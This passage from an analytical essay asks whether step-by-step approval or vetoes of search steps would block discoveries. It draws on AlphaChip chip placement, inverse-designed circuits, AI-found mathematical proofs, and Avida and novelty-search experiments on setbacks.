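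Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) report the most thorough outside comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. When the group published its first results in 2023, Goldie and colleagues objected that it had left out pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other blocks before laying out a new one. They compared this to testing an AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected to the short training runs, limited computing power and older chip technologies.

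Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with a model that Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. They doubled the length of training, used about ten times as many processes to collect experience, and added designs for 7-nanometre chips, which are closer to modern ones. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the new study in December 2025. The table gives its results for two processors, Ariane (133 macros) and BlackParrot (220 macros), in an academic 7-nanometre technology. Lower numbers are better.

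| Method | Ariane: wire (metres) | Ariane: total delay (nanoseconds) | BlackParrot: wire (metres) | BlackParrot: total delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 |
| Cadence's commercial program | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 |

AlphaChip's layout for Ariane used 14% less wire than the human experts' layout but had more delay. Its layout for BlackParrot was the worst on both measures, with 36% more wire than the humans' layout. The commercial program had the shortest wires in eight of the nine combinations of processor and technology. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, had shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of the nine, but AlphaChip did better on total delay in more than half. For the two larger processors,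 human layouts were better overall than AlphaChip's in five of six cases.

Google's objection about pre-training had some merit, because AlphaChip needed 11.4 metres of wire for BlackParrot without pre-training and 8.9 with it. But even with pre-training, AlphaChip did worse than the other methods, and it needed far more computation. For BlackParrot in an older technology, Cheng and colleagues put the computing time at about 21,500 processor-hours for AlphaChip, 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial program.

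Their tests also suggest why a layout with a good training score might not make a good chip. AlphaChip needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts, and commercial software is too slow to evaluate each one, so training relies on the quick estimate $R$. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts with good scores, first by score and then by final measurements. The rank correlations imply that, of two such layouts, the one with the better score had shorter wires about 70% of the time but did better on the slowest signal only about 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

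Goldie and colleagues reply that scores in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real goal, and that a different research group found a better match. They had also criticised the first version of this test for excluding layouts with poor scores, and the repeat excluded some too. Excluding them makes any correlation look weaker, but engineers have to choose among the best layouts. The TPU engineers had raised a similar complaint at the start. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Goldie recalls that they were angry when the developers proudly presented results for a simple estimate of wire length used in academic papers. The engineers wanted to see actual wire lengths, congestion, timing, power and area, so the two teams worked out better estimates together.

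The dispute remains open in 2026. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the 2021 results. Communications of the ACM quotes another critic, Patrick Madden, who thinks Google could settle the matter by running the public tests itself. Google points to its own products. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip has placed a growing share of the floorplan, with shorter wires than in the engineers' own placements.

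Google has little reason to put bad layouts into chips its business depends on, so AlphaChip probably helps with those chips. But engineers chose its layouts only where they were better, so finished chips don't show how well it does on a typical block. Because Google pre-trained AlphaChip on TPU blocks, it might also work better on them than on the processors Cheng and colleagues could test.

Forbidding a layout whose gain is doubtful may lose nothing. As with move 37, a veto loses at most the difference between the forbidden choice and the best one still allowed. For BlackParrot this difference is zero or less, because engineers would choose the commercial program's layout anyway. For Google's five published blocks, it is at most a few per cent of wire length and a larger improvement in the slowest signal. Even that would be lost only if engineers still rejected the curves after an explanation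 and a measurement, and Google's engineers eventually accepted them.

Simulated annealing, the strongest open rival, also takes steps that look wrong. It starts with a complete layout, moves macros at random, and sometimes keeps a change that makes the score worse. Under the standard rule, it keeps a change that worsens the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search. Cheng and colleagues started at $T=0.005$, so a change that worsened the score by 0.005 initially had a 37% chance of being kept. By the end, such a change had practically no chance. An engineer might refuse one of these changes considered alone, but would have no reason to refuse the whole procedure.

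Cheng and colleagues improved their version by running 80 searches in parallel and stopping nine times to replace most of the layouts with copies of the best eight. Together with other changes, this improved the layout score by up to 26% while using a quarter of the processors. Judging intermediate results seems to have helped. But the judgements came at long intervals, and each was of a complete layout with a score, whereas an engineer judging AlphaChip halfway through a layout would have had to guess how the rest would turn out.

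### Radio circuits designed from their behaviour

Some designs are hard to explain, including the radio-frequency circuits that a Princeton University group produced with deep learning and described in *Nature Communications* in 2024. The method is called inverse design. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design*, which covers devices that control light, defines it as giving a machine the desired output and letting it find the geometry. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape, simulate it and adjust it until it behaves well enough.

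Early inverse design used numerical optimisation, which started from scratch for each device. With deep learning, engineers first train a neural network on many shapes and their simulated behaviour. The network learns to predict a shape's behaviour in a fraction of a second, much faster than a full simulation. The engineers then specify the behaviour they want, and a search algorithm tries large numbers of shapes, scoring each by how closely its predicted behaviour matches the target.

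In a radio-frequency circuit, the shape of the metal determines which frequencies pass through it and which bounce back. Human designers mostly combine standard shapes whose effects they know, such as loops and straight lines. A computer search can use almost any pattern of metal, so the best one may look random, and an engineer may be unable to tell which part does a particular job. But the shapes tried along the way are only candidates in that search, like the molecules in Chematica's searches, and nobody has to approve them one by one.

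Engineers can then physically test the finished object. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes this for thin surfaces that filter or absorb electromagnetic waves. The researchers trained a network to predict how a surface would respond, used an algorithm to search for designs that beat published ones, and built three of them. One was a filter with a predicted bandwidth of 54%, which for a filter centred on 10 gigahertz would mean letting through everything from 7.3 to 12.7 gigahertz. An engineer can check the prediction by sending waves of different frequencies at the surface and measuring what passes through, without knowing why the pattern works.

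Measuring the chosen design is especially important after this kind of search, because the search favours designs whose performance the network overestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate amplifiers would all turn 20% of their power into useful signal, and the network's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The candidate with the best prediction will appear to reach about 26.5%, although it is no better than the others. This overestimate grows as the search tries more candidates. It also grows if the network is less accurate for unusual shapes, since the search can include them.

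Engineers can catch some of the network's errors by running the most promising designs through a full simulation, which doesn't share those errors, and then building the ones that still look good. The remaining failures matter less when a reliable test is cheap. If one design in four works, for example, an engineer needs four attempts on average. Inverse design can therefore be useful despite a high failure rate, but engineers shouldn't trust a design just because the program that produced it gave it a high score.

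### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

Physicists can't test a new gravitational-wave detector so cheaply. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Existing detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two perpendicular arms several kilometres long, and reflect them back with mirrors. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts, which changes how the two halves combine. Most of the design problem is making this signal larger than the noise from the light, the mirrors and the ground.

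*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), by Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, describes a computer search for new arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. Some of the resulting designs are more sensitive in simulation than the best human designs. Even a modest improvement is valuable because the number of detectable events grows with the volume of space a detector covers, and a detector that can sense the same event twice as far away covers about eight times the volume.

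A physicist might dismiss one of these layouts at first sight, particularly if it lacks the symmetry of a conventional detector. As with the radio circuits, the physicist would be objecting to a finished design, not to a step in the search. The physicist could still ask for an explanation before anyone spent money on the design.

The explanation matters more for a detector than for a filter, because nobody can build several full-sized detectors and keep the best. A simulated gain might depend on mirrors that absorb less light than real ones, or appear only because the model leaves out a source of noise. Someone who works out which parts of the design produce the gain can find the assumptions it relies on and test those separately, perhaps in a small benchtop experiment. They may also be able to remove parts that do nothing. A second, independently written simulator can catch programming errors,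 but both simulators may leave out the same physics.

### What a simulator can approve

Engineers accept opaque designs based on several checks, each slower and more reliable than the one before. For a chip, the first is AlphaChip's quick estimate, the second is an analysis by commercial software that takes hours or days, and the last is a test of the manufactured chip. AlphaChip's scores are only weakly related to final timing, which suggests that a design can do well on one check and badly on the next. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Mirhoseini counts the return of the first working chip as a major milestone, because an error that the software had missed could have been very expensive.

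An evaluator who can't explain a design can still approve it for uses that resemble the tests it has passed, such as operating a radio filter at the frequencies and temperatures at which it was measured. The filter may behave differently in a hot car or beside another antenna, and an engineer who doesn't understand its pattern has little basis for predicting when it will fail. No measurement has yet confirmed that a complete version of any of the simulated detectors would work. For now, their results justify further simulations and bench experiments, but not building a detector with arms several kilometres long.

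## Mathematical proofs and experts' sense of what is promising

Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, can check a mathematical proof completely, even if it looks strange or no one understands it. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts each line only if it follows logically from earlier lines. An evaluator can therefore judge separately whether a step is valid, meaning that it follows from what came before, and whether it is promising, meaning that it is likely to help.

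Whether a step in a proof is valid is a separate question from whether it is promising. If a number is even, one can validly derive that its square is even, that its cube is even, and so on forever, without getting any closer to the theorem one wants. A rough first sketch of a proof may contain both a false lemma and the idea that eventually works.

Once a correct proof exists, requiring every line to be valid doesn't exclude it, because with enough work it can be written in a form that Lean accepts. Lean can also check proofs too long for a person to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish. A person still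 has to check that the theorem statement expresses the intended problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The requirement could hinder the search for a proof if the agent had to make each line valid before writing the next and could never sketch an argument and repair it later, but nobody needs to impose it that early.

Step-by-step approval could block a discovery if reviewers judge whether each step looks promising. Several AI proofs from 2026 are useful tests of this because mathematicians recorded their impressions of the ideas.

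### An Erdős problem with a customary first move

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are one example, and the numbers from 101 to 200 are another. Number theorists measure the size of such a set by adding up $1/(a\log a)$ for every member $a$. The primes give about 1.637, which is the largest possible total. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is large, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. Jared Lichtman, a specialist in primitive sets, had proved a limit of about 1.399 for sets whose members are all large. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he then got stuck like everyone before him.

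Liam Price, an amateur who didn't know this history, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model found a proof in about 80 minutes.

The proof uses chains of numbers in which each number divides the one before. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain. Much of the earlier work implicitly used a chain that divides by the largest prime factor each time, so that 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. The AI's chain chooses the divisor at random. From $n$ it divides by $q$ with probability

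$$\frac{\Lambda(q)}{\log n}$$

where $\Lambda(q)$ is $\log p$ if $q$ is a prime $p$ or a power of $p$, and 0 otherwise. From 12 there are three possibilities:

| Divide by | Next number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 28% |
| 3 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | 3 | 28% |

The probabilities add up to 1 because $\log 2+\log 3+\log 2=\log 12$, and a similar identity holds for every $n$.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), including Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao, developed the idea into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*. Running the process in reverse gives a random sequence that starts at 1, where each number is a larger multiple of the one before. The probability that the sequence contains a large number $n$ is very close to $1/(n\log n)$. Since the sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set, the probabilities for all the members add up to at most 1.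 Those probabilities are almost the same as the terms of the original sum, so the sum can exceed 1 only slightly.

Alexeev and colleagues think the field had overlooked this method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. They also used it to give a short proof of a conjecture that Lichtman had spent four years proving, and to settle other open questions. According to The Decoder, Tao said the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes.

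An evaluator who ranked possible first moves would probably have preferred the largest prime factor, which had produced most of the progress so far. But an argument that uses only the old chain would apply to a wider class of sets, and Lichtman had already shown that the conjectured limit fails for that class by a factor of about 1.78. So the old chain alone couldn't have proved the conjecture. Alexeev and colleagues make this point in retrospect, but an AI could have made it in advance. A number theorist who saw it would have had little reason to forbid the random chain, which rests on a basic identity.

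### A conjecture that experts believed

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid does well if it is rescaled so that a distance that occurs often becomes 1. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside has 8 others at distance $\sqrt5$, 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$ and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$, because 5 is a sum of two squares in one way, 65 in two ways and 1105 in four. As the rescaled grid grows, the number of unit-distance pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, but more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could reach any such $n^{1+\varepsilon}$, and most experts agreed. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

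The model generalised the grid. A grid point $(a,b)$ corresponds to the number $a+bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. Many larger number systems of this kind, called number fields, include the roots of other equations. Each one gives a grid in a higher dimension, and projecting part of that grid onto the plane gives a set of points. With any single number field, the gain stays below every fixed power of $n$, as it does for the square grid. The model instead used a sequence of fields whose dimension grows with the number of points. The number of unit steps available from each point grows exponentially with the dimension, fast enough to give $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$.

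Someone who judged the number fields one at a time would have had good reason to reject them all. Trying examples on a computer would not have helped either. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which $\delta$ is about $6\times10^{-38}$, so $n^{\delta}$ doesn't reach 2 until $n$ has about $5\times10^{36}$ digits. An evaluator could have recognised this version of the construction as promising only from theory.

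Noga Alon calls the answer surprising and the construction elegant and clever. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was also surprised, but less so after learning that the result was a counterexample, and even less after seeing the construction. With hindsight, he considers it a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He thinks people missed it because several unlikely things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Bloom also cites two co-authors, Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman, on how someone might start to try this approach and then dismiss it, thinking "this can never work".

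This dismissal is good evidence that a competent evaluator might have rejected the approach at first, but weaker evidence that the evaluator would have kept rejecting it after an explanation. The model's written reasoning included the idea that the best arrangements might involve number fields of enormous dimension, which could be a source of counterexamples, and the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." Coding theorists had already used similar infinite sequences of fields, so a specialist in that area might have understood the idea quickly.

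Timothy Gowers, another co-author, had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof roughly by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He guesses that the series for this proof is fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample" and later including a hint to try number fields of increasing dimension. Hints that would let an expert rebuild much of the proof should also persuade an expert that the attempt is worth making.

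### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

This conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read, and experts expected it to be true. A quantum computer can answer some questions after reading far less of the input than an ordinary computer would, usually because the input has a hidden pattern. Around 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a way to show that quantum computers have no exponential advantage of this kind for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

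After a quantum computer reads its input $T$ times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the input bits. Under the conjecture, if this polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, working out which polynomial remains, and repeating until little variation is left.

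PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example:

$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

The fourth bit has an influence of 0.25, while none of the others exceeds 0.02. Before reading anything, the ordinary computer can determine only that the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. After reading the fourth bit, it can determine that the probability is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6.

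Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four specialists who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof extends several existing lines of work and brings them together "in a rather magical way". They were admiring an unexpected combination, and they didn't describe any step they would have rejected.

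In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. If so, the result did not depend on a step that people could not have approved, although a veto could still have delayed it.

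Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced an earlier proof in 2019 but withdrew it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, according to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. A line-by-line check in Lean would have caught a flaw of that kind, but an expert judging whether the approach was promising would probably have missed it, since a route to a proof can look excellent until someone finds the gap.

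### How common surprises are

These cases became well known partly because they were surprising, so they may not be typical. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) uses a broader sample, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

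In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples. Larger samples don't show this pattern. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in the collection of AI results that OpenAI released in October. So human mathematicians, who are exposed to their colleagues' opinions about what is promising, have overturned conjectures in at least as large a share of their results as AI has.

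But counterexamples are only a rough measure of surprise, and Gowers points out that the category is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point $N$ is a sum of three primes. Formally, his $N$ is a counterexample to the claim that exceptions occur beyond every number, but mathematicians sensibly call the result a theorem. A proof can also have a surprising answer, such as the exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication, or reach the expected answer by an unexpected method, as the proof about primitive sets did. Neither share is an estimate of how many results contained a step that experts would have rejected.

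In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. Although he knew the trick better than almost anyone, he was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be less related.

The AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Lean has certified, drew a harsher response. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is computationally hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She wrote that the AI's proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" and complained that it cited earlier work without discussing why that work applied.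 She also suspected that a more natural proof exists.

Moshkovitz might well have refused parts of this argument if asked to approve them one at a time. But many of her objections were to the explanation, and she was reading it on the first night. Other papers in the release were also hard to follow. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". An editor can reasonably reject an unreadable paper, but if the proof has a Lean certificate, the editor can ask for a clearer explanation without doubting the theorem.

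### Whether experts would have forbidden the attempts

Most of these reactions explain why people had not tried an idea, but they are much weaker evidence that those people would have stopped a computer from trying it. Bloom's list of unlikely conditions is largely about how mathematicians spend their time. A person who tries to disprove a widely believed conjecture may lose years of a career. Lichtman spent four years proving a conjecture that his mentors had advised him not to work on. A mentor who gives that advice might still let an AI system spend an afternoon on the problem.

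Failed attempts at proofs are cheap. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model produced its 372 results from about 4,000 problems, and they estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computation. If failures cost as much as successes, the total cost per result was about $1,100 to $11,000. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in *FrontierMath Erdős*, giving each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem on 68 open Erdős problems. The best model solved two of them (3%), at a cost of up to about $10,000 per solution, and the others solved none. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten August results below $2,000 but didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried.

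Under a veto, then, an evaluator would need a reason to forbid an attempt. Doubting that it will work is a poor reason when the attempt costs a few hundred dollars and a failure usually leaves behind only a proof that Lean rejects.

Approval by ranking is more likely to lose a discovery, because the evaluator has to prefer the odd idea to the usual one. The evaluator should rank attempts by their chance of success, not by whether the conjecture seems true. An evaluator who always chose to prove conjectures that seemed true would never have let the model try to disprove the unit distance conjecture. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a conjecture is true, but gives an AI only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof if it is. If the conjecture is false, the expert gives the AI a 1 in 10 chance of finding a counterexample. An attempted proof then has about a 0.1% chance of success and an attempted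 disproof 0.5%, so the expert should rank the disproof first despite believing the conjecture. The expert could also treat an afternoon on each as a single step and approve both, for a few hundred dollars more.

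## Experiments that forbid steps which lower the score

In the searches for matrix multiplication algorithms, forbidding temporary setbacks did not change most of the final counts. Researchers who study evolution with computer programs have run similar experiments and found larger losses. Their evaluator uses only the program's current score and rejects any change that lowers it.

### Programs that evolve logic functions

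Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. Each program is a loop of instructions from a set of 26. Each new copy replaces a neighbouring program, so programs that copy themselves faster gradually take over. A program's fitness is its expected copying rate.

Programs can get extra processor time by reading 32-bit strings and outputting the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, performs logic. It outputs 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Avida rewards nine functions, and the reward grows with the number of nands a function needs. The simplest double a program's processor time. The hardest, EQU, outputs 1 wherever two strings agree. It needs at least five nands and multiplies processor time by 32. The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all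 nine gets about 34 million times as much processor time as one that performs none.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. EQU evolved in 23 of them. In one of these, they traced every ancestor of the successful program. EQU appeared after 111 changes in that line, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it.

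Most of the 18 harmful changes lowered fitness by less than 3%. But one of them, the 110th change overall, cut fitness by more than half because it left the program unable to perform one of the simplest functions. Only two programs had this version of the code, and a copying error in one of their offspring produced EQU at the next step. When Lenski and colleagues undid the 110th change in the program that had just gained EQU, EQU disappeared.

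This shows that the finished program depended on the harmful change, but another line might have reached EQU without it. In five of the 23 successful populations, the change just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, the program needed that change to perform EQU. The other 20 populations did not need a harmful change at that point, although some may have needed one earlier.

The score also has to reward partial progress. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more versions of the code on average. When they withheld the reward for just one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 34% of populations, compared with 46% when every function earned a reward. An evaluator of this kind can therefore miss some useful intermediate results, but not all of them.

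### Forbidding harmful mutations

Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, ran an experiment that blocked mutations that lowered fitness, a test that Lenski's lineage could not provide. Avida ran each mutated copy of a program separately to measure its fitness. If the mutation had lowered fitness, Avida either undid it or kept drawing new mutations until it found one that was allowed, depending on the version of the rule. Covert ran 50 populations under each version and another 50 without the rule. Each population held up to 10,000 programs and evolved for about 45,000 generations.

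Undoing the banned mutations leaves a population with fewer new variants, while redrawing them produces more programs that can't copy themselves. Covert therefore tried five versions of the ban, including two that allowed fitness losses of less than 1%. Populations under all five versions ended with significantly lower fitness than unrestricted ones. The dissertation plots the typical values on a logarithmic scale without listing them, so the size of the difference is hard to state precisely.

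However, under every version of the ban, at least one population matched the best fitness that any unrestricted population reached. Routes without setbacks therefore existed, but populations under the ban were less likely to succeed in the time available. By the strict wording of the third condition, which is about whether any approvable route leads to a result of similar value, the best results in Avida did not depend on harmful steps. The lower chance of success is still a loss for someone who can run only one search.

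Covert also tested a stricter rule that forbade mutations with no effect as well as harmful ones, so every change had to raise fitness. These populations hardly adapted at all. Many steps that seemed pointless were therefore useful later, and an evaluator who demands a visible gain from every step would block them.

### Why a harmful mutation can help

One pair of mutations from an unrestricted population shows how a loss of fitness can lead to a gain. The table gives the program's fitness with each combination of the two mutations, relative to its fitness with neither.

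| Mutations present | Relative fitness |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| First only | 0.91 |
| Second only | about 0.01 |
| Both | 8.00 |

The first mutation slowed copying, so the program needed 282 processor cycles to reproduce instead of 251. The second gave the program EQU if the first was already present, but ruined the program if it wasn't. Each mutation looks like a mistake on its own, so a rule that tests them one at a time rejects both.

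The population could cross this gap because a 9% loss does not eliminate a program immediately. The slower program left descendants, and one of them acquired the second mutation before faster rivals displaced them all.

The first mutation also reversed an earlier change that had made copying faster. A score-based evaluator would have approved that earlier change because it raised fitness, but the change made EQU very hard to reach. Approved steps can lead a search into a dead end, and a ban on steps that lower the score then prevents the search from backing out.

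To test whether the program was stuck, Covert restarted evolution 20 times from the program just before the first mutation and 20 times from the program just after it, forbidding further harmful mutations in all 40 runs. EQU evolved in all 20 runs that started with the first mutation and in none of the 20 that started without it. Covert then lifted the ban and restarted evolution from the earlier program 20 more times. EQU evolved in 13 of these runs, always through a harmful mutation, and nine of them used the same pair of mutations as the original population.

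This is the clearest case so far, in any of these fields, of a result that needed a rejected step, at least from that starting point and in runs of that length. Such cases were rare. The lines of descent leading to the final programs in the 50 unrestricted populations contained 22,263 mutations, of which 626 had lowered fitness by more than 1%. Only 36 of these had become beneficial in combination with a later mutation and survived to the end. Covert repeated the restart experiment for each of the 36. Runs that began with the harmful mutation did significantly better in 11 cases and significantly worse in none. Six of those 11 mutations raised final fitness at least tenfold.

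In one of the other 25, two mutations together produced EQU, and the first to occur lowered fitness by about 4%. In the opposite order, the first would have had no effect and the second would have produced EQU. All 20 restarts from each program reached EQU, so the setback was unnecessary even though it appears in the lineage.

In a post about the later journal paper, Covert adds that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will prove useful. An evaluator in that position can't approve only the useful setbacks and would have to allow hundreds of bad changes to get a few useful ones. That is easy when a bad change wastes a moment of processor time, but much harder when it could injure someone.

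The benefit of allowing harmful mutations also depends on how the search works. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) found that the benefit shrank or disappeared when they made mutations much more common or much rarer, but remained when they let programs exchange parts of their code. Harmful mutations can also help outside Avida. In *From Bad to Good*, Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006) simulated evolving RNA molecules and found that harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones without slowing progress, partly because many became advantageous while they were still spreading. That study did not forbid harmful mutations, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure the effect of a ban.

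### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Another line of research changes what the score rewards. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes. The usual score was the robot's final straight-line distance from the goal, with shorter distances scoring better. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a network that drove the robot into one scored well. To improve further, evolution had to pass through networks that left the robot further away. Lehman and Stanley call a score deceptive when following it leads the search away from a solution.

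Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a network for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a network $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ networks whose final positions were closest to that of $x$, and dist measures how far apart two final positions are. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of earlier networks that were novel in their time. Once many robots have ended in the same dead end, another one that stops there earns almost nothing, while one that reaches an empty corridor scores well even if the corridor leads away from the goal.

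Lehman and Stanley compared both rewards with random selection, which gives every network an arbitrary score. Each run could test up to 250,000 networks. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

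On the hard maze, rewarding progress did as badly as selecting at random, even though random selection never penalises a setback. Removing the misleading score was not enough to solve the maze, because the search also needed a better basis for selection. Similarly, removing a poor evaluator's veto may not be enough for an agent unless it has a good way to decide which setbacks are worthwhile.

Novelty search worked well only under some conditions. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and score-based search in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. On the medium maze both methods always succeeded, although novelty search needed about a third as many tests on average. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search does not tend to refine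 a solution once it has found one, and they suggest combining the two rewards.

Results on a harder task conflict. Lehman and Stanley evolved networks to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Those from novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 for those rewarded for distance. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student paper inspired by their work, found that rewarding progress beat novelty search by a substantial margin in every experiment. A course project is weak evidence against a larger published study, but it suggests that the advantage depends on the details of the task and set-up.

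The comparison is also less direct than Covert's. Evolution under the progress score doesn't strictly forbid setbacks, since networks with lower scores sometimes reproduce. Novelty search also changes the whole reward instead of lifting a single rule. The gap between 3 and 39 successes therefore measures the total damage from following a misleading score, and blocking setbacks causes only part of that damage.

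### An evaluator without foresight

A fitness score is a much cruder evaluator than an expert. It measures only the immediate effect of a change, which corresponds to MONA's formula with the approval reward always set to zero. Someone with a map of the maze could measure the remaining distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, and would then prefer a robot further along the right corridor to one stuck in a dead end beside the goal.

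Foresight would be harder in Avida. To approve the 9% loss in advance, a programmer would have to know that the faster copying code was incompatible with a second change that nobody had yet tried. Judging both changes together would be easy, because running the program with both would reveal the eightfold gain. Covert allowed only one change per copy, to prevent a rare double mutation from bypassing the setback. Lenski and colleagues did allow double mutations, and four of their 23 successful populations gained EQU through one.

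Newer systems can take larger steps. AlphaEvolve's language model can alter several lines of code at once, so it can combine a change that would lower the score on its own with another that more than makes up for it. A rule against lower scores would probably hinder such a system less than it hindered Avida's programs. Similarly, Chematica found a better route to ramelteon once it could evaluate two reactions as a single step.

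The losses in Covert's experiments are therefore likely to be near the upper end of what a veto on temporary setbacks would cause. They could be larger with a human evaluator, who can also reject steps that a score would allow. Avida did not reject mutations for looking strange, and the ordinary ban allowed every mutation that left fitness unchanged. An evaluator who also rejected changes with no effect on the score would be closer to Covert's strictest rule, under which the populations barely adapted.

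## Training language models on approval instead of outcomes

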